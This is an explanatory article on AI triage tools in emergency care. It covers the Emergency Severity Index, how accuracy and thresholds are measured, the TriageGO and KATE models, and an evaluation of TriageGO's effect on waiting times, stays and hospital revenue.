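# AI triage tools in emergency and clinical care: time savings, clinical judgement and safety

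## How patients are put in order, and where AI tools come in

Triage means sorting patients by urgency to decide whom to see first and where. Emergency departments need it because patients arrive faster than beds and staff come free, and because the order they arrive in has little to do with how sick they are. American emergency departments had more than 143 million visits in 2018, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). AI triage tools are programs that estimate how urgent a patient, a scan or a request for care is, and recommend who should come first. In emergency departments, these tools are added to triage that nurses already do by set rules, so their value depends on how well nurses do with those rules alone.

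### Four questions at the door

In most US departments the rules are the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale that the emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel developed in 1998. The Emergency Nurses Association, which now owns the scale, puts its use at 94% of US emergency departments. A nurse with triage experience assigns the level by asking four questions in a fixed order:

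1. Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention right now? A patient in cardiac arrest or with a severe allergic reaction does, and gets level 1.
2. Is the situation high-risk, is the patient newly confused or drowsy, or is there severe pain or distress? Signs of a stroke, or a fever during chemotherapy, mean level 2.
3. How many types of resource will it take to decide what happens to the patient? Two or more give level 3, one gives level 4, none gives level 5.
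4. Are the vital signs worrying? In an adult that means a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92%. If so, the nurse considers a more urgent level.

"Resource" has a narrow meaning here. All blood and urine tests together count as one resource, an X-ray counts as another, and tablets, tetanus shots and crutches do not count.

One of the handbook's practice cases is a 22-year-old who has had pain in the lower right abdomen since early morning. The nurse finds no need for immediate lifesaving treatment and no sign of high risk, expects blood tests, intravenous fluid and a CT scan, and sees normal vital signs. The nurse therefore assigns level 3, and the patient sits in the waiting room if no bed is free. If the patient gets worse, the nurse can change the level. A physician later takes the history, examines the patient, orders the tests and decides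 on discharge, admission or surgery.

Small differences between patients at the desk change this route. Another of the handbook's patients, aged 28, also has abdominal pain, but her last period was eight weeks ago, her heart rate is 120 and her blood pressure is 92/50. She moves from level 3 to level 2 at the fourth question because she may be bleeding from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy. A healthy 19-year-old with a sore throat gets level 4 and in many hospitals goes to a fast track, a separate area for minor cases.

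With the Manchester scale, common in Europe, the nurse follows one of 53 flowcharts to assign one of five colours, from red for immediate to blue for non-urgent (van Wegen, Fransen and colleagues, 2025, *The association between urgency level and hospital admission, mortality and resource utilization*). Each colour also has a time within which a physician should see the patient, whereas ESI levels have no such times. An ESI level is meant to describe only the patient's risk, but the Emergency Nurses Association warns that nurses in crowded departments have tended to fit the level to the number of free beds, and that colleagues sometimes press them to downgrade a patient.

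### The crowded middle

Most patients end up at level 3. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5,315,176 adult visits from 2016 to 2020 to the 21 emergency departments of Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a large health system. Nurses put 61.4% of the visits at level 3, 17.5% at level 2 and 0.6% at level 1. In two Dutch departments that use the ESI, van Wegen and colleagues found 68.7% at level 3.

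The third question explains much of this. A patient who needs a blood test and an X-ray qualifies for level 3, and leaves it only if the nurse can recognise danger at the desk. Level 3 therefore includes both people who will go home in two hours and people who will need surgery that night. In the Dutch ESI departments, it included 92% of all patients with chest pain, which can mean a pulled muscle or a heart attack. The review *Adult Triage in the Emergency Department* reports the same weakness in the common five-level scales, which define levels 3 and 4 less precisely than levels 1, 2 and 5.

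Space adds to the problem. According to *NHAMCS Validation of Emergency Severity Index*, most departments have dedicated areas for the two ends of the scale, with resuscitation rooms for the sickest patients and a fast track for minor cases. Level-3 patients have to wait for an ordinary bed. In *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times*, Wang, Sambamoorthi and colleagues (2025) counted 173,856 level-3 visits to one Texas emergency department over three years. Patients waited 30 minutes or more in 48% of those visits. The share was 21% when the department was not crowded and 67% when it was badly overcrowded. The ESI gives nurses no rule for ranking two waiting level-3 patients against each other, which is one reason developers of AI tools have concentrated on this group.

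### Undertriage, overtriage and who pays

Undertriage means giving a patient a less urgent level than the condition warrants. Overtriage means giving a more urgent one.

Undertriaged patients wait longer for care. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) measured the delays for 5,929 patients at the same Californian departments. Undertriaged patients with an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, waited 46 minutes for a physician to order a CT scan, compared with 37 minutes for correctly triaged patients. They also spent 359 minutes in the department instead of 295. When undertriaged patients had bleeding around the brain, physicians ordered the scan only 2.4 minutes later than for correctly triaged patients, but ordered a drug to lower blood pressure 33 minutes later. The study did not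 measure deaths, and physicians disagree about how much early blood-pressure treatment helps in brain bleeds, so harm from these delays is plausible but not shown.

Heart attacks that show up on an electrocardiogram (ECG) were the exception. For these, undertriage changed the time to key test orders by less than a minute, probably because nurses in these departments follow a protocol for getting a rapid ECG (the median time to the order was under five minutes). This simple rule for one complaint made up for errors in the ranking without prediction software.

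Overtriage can harm other patients. Someone ranked too high takes a bed and a physician's attention ahead of someone sicker, and the department becomes more crowded and may run unnecessary tests. Reducing either undertriage or overtriage also tends to increase the other. A nurse who moves every doubtful case up to level 2 will miss fewer emergencies but make the real ones wait longer.

### How often nurses get it wrong

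Sax and colleagues measured mistriage across five million visits using a definition that a computer could apply to the records. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses sorted treatments into four tiers of seriousness, then compared each assigned triage level with what happened afterwards. A level-3 patient counted as undertriaged if the visit included a treatment from either of the two most critical tiers. A patient at level 2 or 3 counted as overtriaged if they used fewer than two resources. Clinicians who reviewed 200 charts without seeing the computer's classifications agreed with them 96% of the time.

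By this definition, nurses mistriaged 32.2% of visits, overtriaging 28.9% and undertriaging 3.3%. The undertriage rate is low mainly because few visitors are critically ill. Among patients who needed critical treatment, nurses had put about a third at level 3 or a less urgent level. Some patients with septic shock were at level 3, and some who needed clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke were at level 4. Undertriage rates also varied threefold between departments.

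The definition sets a harsh standard for nurses, though, because it compares a decision made in minutes with what hours of care later revealed. It also conflicts with the ESI in places. The current handbook puts a health worker with a needle-stick injury at level 2, because preventive drugs have to start early. If that visit involves one set of blood tests and some tablets, it uses a single resource and counts as overtriage. A stable heart-attack patient who gets level 2 and reaches the catheterisation laboratory within the hour counts as undertriaged, even though the Emergency Nurses Association does not class that procedure as a lifesaving intervention. Sax and colleagues also report a stricter count of "meaningful" errors, with 57,794 visits undertriaged and 373,958 overtriaged. Together these make up about 8% of all visits, which is probably the fairer measure of nurses' errors. All of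 these figures come from version 4 of the ESI; version 5 appeared in 2023, after the study period.

One cause of undertriage looks fixable. In 24,181 undertriaged level-3 visits, the patient later received a drug from the second most critical tier. In about half of those visits the drug was concentrated glucose, which treats dangerously low blood sugar. More than half of the patients who got it were already taking insulin or a similar diabetes drug. That information was in the electronic record, which a busy nurse has little time to search but a program could check at once.

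### Reading an accuracy figure

The measures researchers use for AI tools apply equally to nurses. The table gives the Californian results per 10,000 visits, in round numbers calculated from the published rates. Patients count as flagged urgent if they were assigned level 1 or 2, and as actually urgent if they received critical treatment.

| Nurse's level | Needed critical treatment | Did not need it | Total |
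|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 (flagged) | 205 | 1,610 | 1,815 |
| 3, 4 or 5 (not flagged) | 105 | 8,080 | 8,185 |
| Total | 310 | 9,690 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity, the share of urgent patients who are flagged, is 66% (205 of 310). Specificity, the share of non-urgent patients who are not flagged, is 83% (8,080 of 9,690). Positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who turn out to be urgent, is 11% (205 of 1,815). It is low because only about 3 visitors in 100 are critically ill, so even a modest error rate among the other 97 produces far more false flags than true ones. Many of the 1,610 patients who were flagged but not urgent still belonged at level 2, since chest pain deserves a quick look even when it proves harmless. But anyone who works with such flags, whether from a nurse or a program, will find that roughly eight in nine flagged patients are not critically ill.

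Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the threshold for flagging a patient. If nurses also flagged level 3 patients, they would miss far fewer critical patients but would flag four in five visitors. The area under the curve (AUC) sums up performance across all possible thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen urgent patient scores higher than a randomly chosen non-urgent one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. But a hospital has to pick one threshold, and a tool with an excellent AUC can still miss many urgent patients if that threshold is badly chosen.

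The choice of outcome matters as much. Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, drew on 27 studies with 510,777 patients for their pooled estimates. For admission to intensive care, the ESI had a sensitivity of 82%, a specificity of 82% and an AUC of 0.88. For death soon after the visit, sensitivity was again 82%, but specificity was 71% and the AUC was 0.83. Sensitivity for death ranged from 46% to 100% in individual studies. Both pooled sensitivities are well above the 66% that Sax and colleagues found in California, probably in part because Sax and colleagues also counted treatments, such as glucose injections, that patients can receive without entering intensive care or dying. A claim that a tool is more accurate than the ESI therefore means little unless both were tested on the same patients and against the same outcome.

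Tests of AI triage tools also overstate accuracy when they include information that a nurse wouldn't have at triage. *From Triage to Discharge* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-processing research for emergency departments, found that these tests typically use notes and records containing information from later in the visit. Even without this problem, accuracy on past records doesn't show whether using the tool makes a department faster or its patients healthier.

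### Who receives the recommendation

AI tools now sit at several points on the patient's route, and a different person reads the output at each.

Before a patient reaches hospital, an AI tool may analyse an emergency call as it happens or sort written requests to a general practice. For emergency calls, the output goes to the call handler, who decides how fast an ambulance should leave and in many services is neither a nurse nor a physician. In general practice, it goes to the general practitioner or the staff who sort the day's requests. Dutch ambulance control rooms, general-practice centres and some emergency departments all use the same scale, the Netherlands Triage Standard, which van Wegen and colleagues describe as running from U0 (resuscitation) to U5 (the patient can wait until the next working day).

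The triage nurse receives the AI tool's output. Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, describes one tool, Infermedica, at a public hospital in Istanbul. The nurse enters the patient's age, sex and one to three symptoms, answers follow-up questions, and gets back a risk score with a recommended category. Risk-score tools use the patient's data to predict outcomes such as intensive care, then convert the prediction into a triage level. Language-model tools work from notes or conversation. Of the 46 papers on them that Srirag and colleagues surveyed, 35 dealt with diagnosis and five with triage, and none reported a system in use in an emergency department. With either kind of tool, the nurse can override the recommendation, and the emergency physician who later treats the patient may see only the final level.

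The scan queue comes later, after a physician has examined the patient and ordered imaging. A worklist tool checks each new scan for signs of an urgent finding, such as bleeding in the brain, and moves suspicious scans up the list. The radiologist receives the flag and reads the scan, while the emergency physician waits for the report. If the tool misses an urgent finding, the radiologist still reads the scan, but later, because flagged scans move ahead of it.

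## From a patient's data to a recommended urgency level

TriageGO is a risk-score tool that runs inside the electronic health record and recommends an urgency level from 1 to 5 to the triage nurse. Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed it and later moved it into a start-up, StoCastic. The diagnostics group Danaher acquired the tool in late 2022 and offers it only in the United States, according to Radiometer's *Study finds that new AI-enabled tool, TriageGO, is associated with improved triage* (2025).

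### Inside TriageGO

The nurse collects the same information as for the ESI. According to *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), the program uses the patient's age, sex, how they arrived, their chief complaint, active medical problems from their record, and five vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature and systolic blood pressure).

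From these inputs the program estimates three probabilities:

- Critical care, meaning that the patient dies in hospital or enters intensive care.
- Emergency surgery, meaning an operation within 12 hours of the decision to admit, discharge or transfer the patient.
- Admission to hospital.

The developers fit the models separately for each hospital, using data from its past visits. The original version was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of splits, such as whether the patient's heart rate is above 110.

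Thresholds then turn the probabilities into a level. If the risk of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough, the program recommends level 1 or 2. For everyone else, the probability of admission decides between levels 3, 4 and 5. This replaces the ESI's estimate of how many resources a patient will need, so some patients who would have been level 3 get a different level. For example, a young adult who needs a blood test and an X-ray but will almost certainly go home is a level 3 under the ESI but can be a level 4 under TriageGO. In *Electronic Tool, Clinical Judgment Replace Electronic Severity Index Triage System* (2017), Scott Levin, who led the development, says that a patient with abdominal pain who would have been level 3 might move up to level 2 because the data point to a higher risk of appendicitis, while one with a headache might move down to level 4 and go to the fast track.

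The nurse also sees a short written reason for the recommendation. The program derives it from Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a result among the inputs that produced it. Suppose the model predicts a 1% risk of critical care for the average patient. Adding only this patient's fast heart rate raises the prediction to 3%, adding only the patient's age raises it to 2%, and adding both raises it to 6%. The heart rate contributes 2 points if it is added first and 4 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. By the same method, age gets 2. Together they account for the whole rise from 1% to 6%. These values explain how the model calculated its prediction. The calculation can be sound even when the model lacks the most important fact about the patient, and the values don't show whether the explanation helps nurses decide.

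TriageGO recommends an urgency level within seconds, but it can't detect that a patient is grey and sweating. Nurses who override a recommendation can record why, and the developers use those reasons to revise the tool.

### KATE and the choice of training target

KATE, made by the company Mednition, also recommends a level from 1 to 5, but it predicts the ESI level directly, without first predicting intensive care or admission. Ivanov, Wolf and colleagues built it using data from 147,052 visits to two American emergency departments (*Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning*, 2020). Mednition funded the work, and most of the authors were its employees or contractors.

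KATE uses free text as well as numbers. Language processing picks out medical terms from the nurse's notes and matches them to a standard medical dictionary, so that "chest pain", "denies chest pain" and "history of myocardial infarction" become three separate inputs. Other inputs record how long the symptoms have lasted, how many vital signs are in a danger zone and whether the patient matches one of the ESI handbook's high-risk descriptions. The model then builds decision trees in sequence, each fitted mainly to the cases that earlier trees got wrong. A nurse manager at UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts, which uses KATE, gave the example of a patient who reports a fever but doesn't mention having sickle cell disease (TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage*). KATE can find the disease in the record and alert the nurse that this fever is more dangerous than most.

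The larger difference between the two tools is the training target, the answer a model learns to reproduce from past visits. Developers can choose among three main targets: the urgency level a nurse assigned, the level an expert panel would have assigned, and what later happened to the patient.

Nurses' triage levels are easy to obtain because every visit has one, but a model trained on them learns the nurses' mistakes along with their skill. If nurses at a hospital often put early sepsis at level 3, the model will learn to do the same. Testing the model against the same nurses' levels then hides the problem, because the test counts each correction of a nurse's mistake as an error.

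Mednition had experts correct part of the training data. Two emergency physicians and an emergency nurse with a doctorate reviewed 19,652 records in which an early version of KATE had disagreed with the nurse, and changed the level in 59% of them. That is not the nurses' overall error rate, because the records were chosen for disagreement. For the final test, three clinicians independently graded a random sample of other visits and settled their differences by discussion. KATE matched the agreed level in 75.9% of the 729 usable records, and the nurses in 59.8%. Without the corrected training records, KATE matched it in 71.1%. The corrections mattered most at level 2, where they raised KATE's accuracy from 68% to 80%. Nurses had assigned level 2 to only 41% of the patients whom the three clinicians placed there.

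An expert panel can teach a model to apply the ESI as intended, but only as well as the experts can apply it from a written record. Unlike the nurses, the panel hadn't seen the patients. Each expert, working alone, matched the group's final answer only 72% to 78% of the time, despite having helped to decide it. The study's clinicians supplied both the corrections in the training data and the answers in the test. The result therefore shows that KATE learned to grade records much as this team did, but not that the patients it moved to a more urgent level were in more danger than the nurses had thought.

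Judging urgency by later outcomes avoids the argument about whose opinion is right, because whether a patient entered intensive care is a recorded fact. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) funded early work on TriageGO, and its *HopScore* page gives the reasons for moving away from the ESI: the scale has no link to critical outcomes, depends heavily on subjective judgement and separates patients poorly. When the developers tested the original version on 172,726 past visits, it assigned 14,326 level-3 patients to a more urgent level. Of these, 6.2% went on to need critical care or an emergency procedure, compared with 1.7% of level-3 patients. This is evidence of better sorting, but only on past records, and no nurse acted on the tool's ratings at the time.

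But outcomes record what happened after treatment, and good early treatment can prevent the outcome that would have marked a patient as urgent. For example, a woman with a severe allergic reaction might get adrenaline within minutes, recover under observation and go home that evening. She needed help faster than almost anyone else in the department, but her record shows no intensive care, surgery or admission, so the training data would label her the same as someone with a sprained ankle. Ivanov and colleagues raise this objection to outcome-trained tools, and name low blood sugar and opioid overdose as further examples. Low blood sugar was behind many of the undertriaged visits in California, and an outcome-trained model could repeat that error because many of these patients recover quickly once treated.

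The problem can get worse once the tool is in use. If the tool works, nurses move high-risk patients up the queue, physicians treat them earlier and fewer of them reach intensive care. A model retrained on those records will then underestimate the risk to similar patients.

The perspective article *Toward Child-Centred Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Emergency Medicine* goes further and states without qualification that triage is not intended to predict patient outcomes. That is too sweeping, because a patient's risk of needing intensive care is relevant to who should be seen first. But the objection is partly right, because urgency depends on how much a patient loses by waiting. Someone with advanced cancer may have a high risk of dying in hospital and yet lose little from an hour's delay, while the same delay could kill the woman with the allergic reaction.

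None of the three targets directly measures the harm of waiting, and all can carry over past inequalities in how patients were treated. Outcomes are probably the best guide for slow or hidden illness, where nurses miss danger that only becomes clear later. For conditions that are deadly but quick to treat, a fixed rule is safer, such as assigning level 1 to every patient with a suspected severe allergic reaction, whatever the model predicts.

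### Choosing the threshold

Someone has to decide how high a model's predicted probability must be before the tool recommends a more urgent level. For example, one model could be applied at two different thresholds to the same 10,000 visits, in which 100 patients need critical care.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 80% |
| Critical patients flagged | 80 | 90 |
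| Critical patients missed | 20 | 10 |
| Other patients flagged wrongly | 990 | 1,980 |
| All patients flagged | 1,070 | 2,070 |
| Positive predictive value | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.8% | 99.9% |

At the higher threshold, 80 of the 1,070 flagged patients need critical care, or about one in 13. At the lower threshold, 90 of 2,070 do, or one in 23. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who don't need critical care, is above 99% at both thresholds. But a tool that never flagged anyone would score 99.0%, because 9,900 of the 10,000 patients don't need critical care.

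Lowering the threshold finds 10 more critical patients and wrongly flags 990 others, or 99 for each extra critical patient found. The change is worth making only if missing one critical patient is at least 99 times as bad as moving one ordinary patient up the queue. Many clinicians would accept that ratio in a quiet department, but in a crowded one the false flags also delay critical patients. A department with 200 visits a day would flag about 21 patients daily at the higher threshold and 41 at the lower one. If it can see only 25 of them promptly, the extra flags mostly lengthen the urgent queue.

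By the same reasoning, if a missed case is *R* times as bad as a false flag, the tool should flag every patient whose risk is above 1/(1 + *R*). This threshold is 1% when *R* is 99 and 5% when *R* is 19.

Data cannot settle what *R* should be, because *R* expresses a judgement about harm. The department's senior nurses and physicians should therefore choose it, together with the managers responsible for its beds and staff. The developer should use the hospital's own records to show them how many patients each possible threshold would have missed and how many it would have flagged. This is harder when the thresholds are secret. The maker's 2023 white paper, *TriageGO System Helps Johns Hopkins ED*, leaves the cut-off values out of its diagram for proprietary reasons. It does show a target for how many patients should fall into each level, which suggests that the developers set the thresholds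 partly to reduce the number of patients in level 3. Hinson and Levin (2023) likewise write in a magazine for emergency physicians that developers can adapt such algorithms to a department's resources and operational objectives as well as its patients. This is reasonable, provided the hospital knows how many emergencies the algorithm would miss under the distribution of patients it has asked for.

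KATE has no separate step for converting risk into a level, but its training labels still reflect the trade-off. The expert panel assigned 21% of the test patients to level 1 or 2, KATE assigned 20%, and the nurses had assigned 12%. A hospital that adopts KATE therefore also adopts something close to the panel's view of how cautious to be.

Kaiser Permanente researchers in California are planning a different design. They expect their tool to display a separate risk for each outcome, according to AHRQ's *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*. A nurse could then weigh, for example, a 4% risk of needing intensive care against how the patient looks. But two nurses might treat the same 4% differently, which is the inconsistency these tools are supposed to reduce.

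### What a high AUC leaves open

Most published studies of these models report the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. The most recent attempt to combine their results, *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, October 2026), included 27 studies of digital triage, but only four, published from 2018 to 2021, were similar enough to pool. All four used models to predict critical care or deterioration in adults. The pooled AUC was 0.874, so the models would rank a patient who had one of these outcomes above a patient who did not about 87% of the time.

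The 95% prediction interval ran from 0.803 to 0.922. The AUC of a similar tool in a new setting would be expected to fall in this range, which matters more than the average to a hospital thinking of buying one. The average may be slightly too high, because when a study tested several models without naming a main one, the reviewers took the one with the highest AUC. They also rated the risk of bias in 14 prediction-model studies and judged it low in only one.

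The models' AUC of 0.874 doesn't show that they beat nurses either. Wandl and colleagues' pooled AUC for the ESI is almost the same, at 0.88, though it comes from different patients and outcomes. Comparisons within a single study are fairer, and the models did better than conventional triage in every one, by 0.065 to 0.120. Ashour and colleagues could not pool these differences because the studies didn't report how uncertain they were.

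The reviewers used studies that reported results at a particular threshold to model what might happen in 10,000 visits. Compared with conventional triage, AI-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients and escalate 45 to 120 more patients who were not critically ill. This looks like a far better trade-off than 99 false flags for each patient found. One reason is that the model compares AI-assisted triage with conventional triage, whereas the table above compares two settings of one tool.

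Another reason is the assumed share of critically ill patients. Where a study didn't report it, the reviewers typically assumed 5% to 10% of visits, well above the roughly 3% that needed critical treatment in California. Suppose the low ends of both ranges, 12 missed cases prevented and 45 escalations added, came from a department where 5% of patients are critically ill. At a department with 1%, the same change in sensitivity and specificity would prevent about two missed cases and add about 47 escalations. The modelled trade-off is best read as an illustration, and a hospital should redo the calculation with its own numbers.

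Even a true AUC of 0.95 would not show that patients benefit. Much of the score comes from easy pairs that any nurse would rank correctly, such as a patient in septic shock and a patient with a sore throat. The tool helps only if it leads a nurse to correct a misjudgment, a bed and a physician are available, and earlier treatment makes a difference for that patient's condition. Past records can't test any of these steps. Studies of departments before and after launch can test some of them. Levin and colleagues report shorter stays at three hospitals after TriageGO's introduction, but shorter stays are not evidence of better health.

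### Calibration, and moving to another hospital

The AUC also doesn't measure whether predicted risks match actual rates, so halving or doubling every prediction wouldn't change it. A model is well calibrated if, among 1,000 patients to whom it gives a 2% risk, about 20 turn out to need critical care. Suppose a hospital that takes the sickest patients in its region installs the model, and 40 of every 1,000 patients given a 2% risk there need critical care. The model may still rank patients as well as before, in which case its AUC stays the same. But if the threshold for level 2 is 3%, the model will assign these patients to level 3 or a less urgent level although their real risk is 4%, and they may wait longer than they should.

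This kind of error is fairly easy to fix. The developer compares predictions with outcomes at the new hospital and adjusts the scale, leaving the rest of the model alone. A study of 5,605 children at two public hospitals in Kenya, *Comparison between the Smart Triage model and the Emergency Triage Assessment*, combined a risk model with a set of danger signs that trigger emergency status on their own. Recalibrating the model raised the share of children classed as non-urgent from 37% to 47%, a difference of hundreds of children. The emergency group stayed at about 21%, and in both versions it included the same 39 of the 49 children who died.

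Recalibration is not enough when an input means something different at the new hospital. In Levin's example, patients who arrive by ambulance at Howard County General Hospital in suburban Maryland are usually sicker than the others, but some patients at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore use the ambulance simply as transport. A model trained at Howard County would rank those patients too high at Johns Hopkins, and a model trained at Johns Hopkins could give too little weight to ambulance arrivals at Howard County. These errors put patients in the wrong order, so the AUC falls as well. Differences in record-keeping have a similar effect. If one hospital keeps careful lists of patients' medical problems and another doesn't, a blank list is good evidence of health only at the first.

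Outcomes also vary between hospitals. Intensive care units differ in which patients they accept, and physicians are more likely to admit patients who have no one to look after them at home. A model that predicts admission accurately has therefore partly learned one hospital's admission practices.

Most studies do little to test for any of this. In *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models*, one of the four studies in the pooled estimate, Raita, Goto and colleagues (2019) trained their models on a random 70% of the adult visits in a national survey and tested them on the rest. Such a test shows whether a model works on new patients from the same source, but not whether it works at a hospital that records or treats patients differently. Ivanov and colleagues tested KATE only at the two hospitals that had supplied its training data, and even there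 its accuracy was 80% at one and 72% at the other. It was also less accurate for children (67%) than for adults (79%). KATE identified four of the 14 children whom the panel put at level 2, as many as the nurses did.

To account for differences between hospitals, TriageGO's developers build a model for each site. This fits the model to local patients, but a good result at one hospital applies only to that hospital's model, so the next hospital needs its own test. Small departments also have few critical cases for a model to learn from. A department with 20,000 visits a year, of which 1% need critical care, produces only 200 such cases annually. Borrowing data from other hospitals adds cases but brings back the differences that the local model was meant to avoid. Kaiser Permanente's team will have to weigh these tradeoffs across 21 departments whose patients, visit numbers and resources differ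 widely.

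## What changed in emergency departments that adopted these tools

The best-documented launch of a risk-score tool is that of TriageGO at three emergency departments of Yale New Haven Health, a hospital system in Connecticut. *Impact of artificial intelligence–based triage decision support on emergency department care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, 2025) covers 174,648 visits and compares the 180 days before each department's launch with the 180 days after.

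### More patients at the bottom of the scale

The clearest change was in the triage levels nurses assigned. Levin and colleagues reused the study's data for an economic analysis and give the counts for levels 3 to 5. Subtracting those counts from the totals gives the top row below.

| Triage level | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
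| 4 or 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |

Nurses also recognised more of the sickest patients. Among patients who later died in hospital or entered intensive care, the share at level 1 or 2 rose from 78.8% to 83.1%, though about one in six were still at level 3 or below. The share of all patients at level 1 or 2 fell, so the rise seems to reflect better sorting rather than nurses moving more patients up in general, which would have meant more overtriage. Taylor and colleagues observed no change for patients who needed emergency surgery.

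This result concerns how patients were ranked, and it doesn't show that any of those four extra patients lived longer or recovered better because of the higher level. The measure also favours TriageGO a little, since critical care is one of the outcomes its developers trained it to predict. And a physician who knows a patient was assigned level 2 may be quicker to ask for an intensive care bed, which would make the level look more accurate than it was.

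The median time from arrival to a care area also fell, from 12 minutes to 8, and the median length of stay fell from 311 minutes to 292.

Levin and colleagues attribute the saved time mainly to less sick patients. When the tool moves someone who will almost certainly go home from level 3 to level 4, that patient no longer waits for a bed and instead goes to the fast track or to an area where staff treat patients in chairs. Both work quickly because every case there is simple. The patient gets home sooner, and the bed goes to the next level-3 patient.

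The main risk comes from the same mechanism, because each patient whom the tool moves from level 3 to level 4 goes somewhere with less monitoring on the basis of a prediction. The critical care figures suggest that the increase in speed did not lead nurses using the tool to miss more emergencies, at least of the kind that end in intensive care. The figures can't rule out harm to patients with dangerous conditions that rarely lead there.

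### How much of the change the tool caused

Taylor and colleagues compared each department with its own past, and not with departments that lacked TriageGO over the same months, so anything else that changed around the launch could have contributed to the results.

Timing is one possible explanation. Launches ran from 19 May 2021 to 4 April 2023. At the first site, the 180 days before launch ran from late November to mid-May, and the 180 days after it ran from mid-May to mid-November. At the last site, these periods ran from October to early April and from April to the start of October. Both comparisons were therefore between a winter and a summer. In winter, respiratory infections fill hospital wards, and admitted patients can spend hours in the emergency department waiting for a bed. The first site's "before" period also fell during the pandemic, when many people with minor problems stayed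 away from hospitals.

The mix of patients may also have changed. The departments had 7,840 more visits after the launches than before. If many of the additional visitors had minor complaints, the share of patients at levels 4 and 5 would have risen and the median stay would have fallen even without the tools. But this can't explain the whole shift. Even if every additional visitor had been a minor case, the share at levels 4 and 5 would have reached only 30.4%, rather than the actual 35.4%. The number of level-3 patients also fell by more than 4,000, even though total visits rose. It is hard to see what else would have led nurses to assign level 3 less often, so the tool very probably caused much of the shift between levels.

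The evidence that the tool saved time is weaker. A quarter of patients stayed longer than 554 minutes before launch and longer than 496 afterwards, a drop of 58 minutes. The quickest quarter left within 182 minutes before and 173 afterwards, a drop of only 9. A fast track should save most of its time among people with simple problems and short stays. Patients who stay nine hours are often waiting for a ward bed, and a triage level doesn't free one. A larger share of minor cases would explain some of this pattern, and emptier wards in summer could explain more.

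Taylor and colleagues adjusted for differences between the two periods and attributed 15.6 of the 19 minutes to the tool, or 5% of the original stay. Adjustment covers only differences that were recorded and included in the model. However, more visits normally mean longer stays, and these departments became faster while seeing over 9% more patients. The staggered launches add a little more support, because no single event in one month could have produced the change at all three sites. The tool probably saved some minutes, but 15.6 is better treated as an upper estimate than as the expected result at another hospital.

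The study's financial ties are another reason for caution. The tool's maker paid for the study, and one author, the emergency physician Jeremiah Hinson, is entitled to royalties from TriageGO. This doesn't make the counts wrong, but the people who chose the comparison periods and adjustments had an interest in the result, and no independent group has yet repeated the analysis.

### What the minutes are worth

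Levin and colleagues also estimated how much a hospital could pay for such a tool without losing money. For a 5% gain in efficiency, their estimate is either $66.02 or $4.69 a visit, depending only on how they count costs.

If a department is always full, shorter stays make room for more patients. With a 5% gain, it could handle 105 visits instead of 100. Each visit brings in $1,698 on average and costs $1,600.

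Levin and colleagues treat 70% of the $1,600 cost of a visit as fixed, because nurses, rooms and scanners have to be there around the clock whether or not the extra patients come. Another 20% is supplies and drugs, which rise with each patient, and 10% is overtime and agency staff, which depend on the total hours of care. In a full department those hours stay the same, because more patients each stay for less time. An extra visit therefore adds only the cost of supplies and drugs, about $320, and leaves the hospital about $1,380. Five extra visits leave about $6,900, or roughly $66 for each of the 105 visits.

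Policy analysts usually assign every visit its full average cost. By that method, one extra visit leaves only $98 after costs, five extra visits leave $490, and the break-even price falls to less than $5.

In a third case, which matters for quieter departments, no additional patients come, so shorter stays bring in no revenue. The tool can then pay for itself only if managers cut overtime and agency work by 5%, and the break-even price is $8.00. Under the policy analysts' method there is no saving, so any price is a loss.

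The Yale departments had $15.4 million of additional revenue over the 180 days. The manager's method converts this into $12.6 million of additional margin, and the other method into $0.9 million. The second figure is lower than the method as described would produce, because costs in the calculation rise in line with revenue. If the cost of a visit had stayed at $1,600, the gain would have been about $3 million. The revenue figure comes from the hospitals' billing records, but Levin and colleagues estimated the costs by assuming a profit margin of 5.8%, adapted from a 2014 study of national data, and taking the split between fixed and variable costs from earlier publications.

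All these sums assume that the tool brought in the additional patients, which is the weakest step in the analysis. A faster department could gain patients because fewer people give up and leave, but the visit counts imply that the share leaving early fell only from 2.3% before the launches to 2.2% afterwards. That would explain perhaps 140 of the almost 7,800 additional completed visits. The departments may also have accepted more ambulances or transfers, but the end of the pandemic seems at least as likely a cause of the increase. If the patients would have come anyway, the tool can be credited with helping staff cope with them, but not with the $15.4 million.

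The higher price is a fair guide to the finances of a hospital that turns ambulances away every evening. It doesn't measure benefit to the public, because the additional revenue comes from insurers and patients. A public system with a fixed budget gains nothing from billing more visits and should start from the $8.00 case, using its own staffing costs. Levin and colleagues say that the model's values reflect the US payment system and would need replacing elsewhere.

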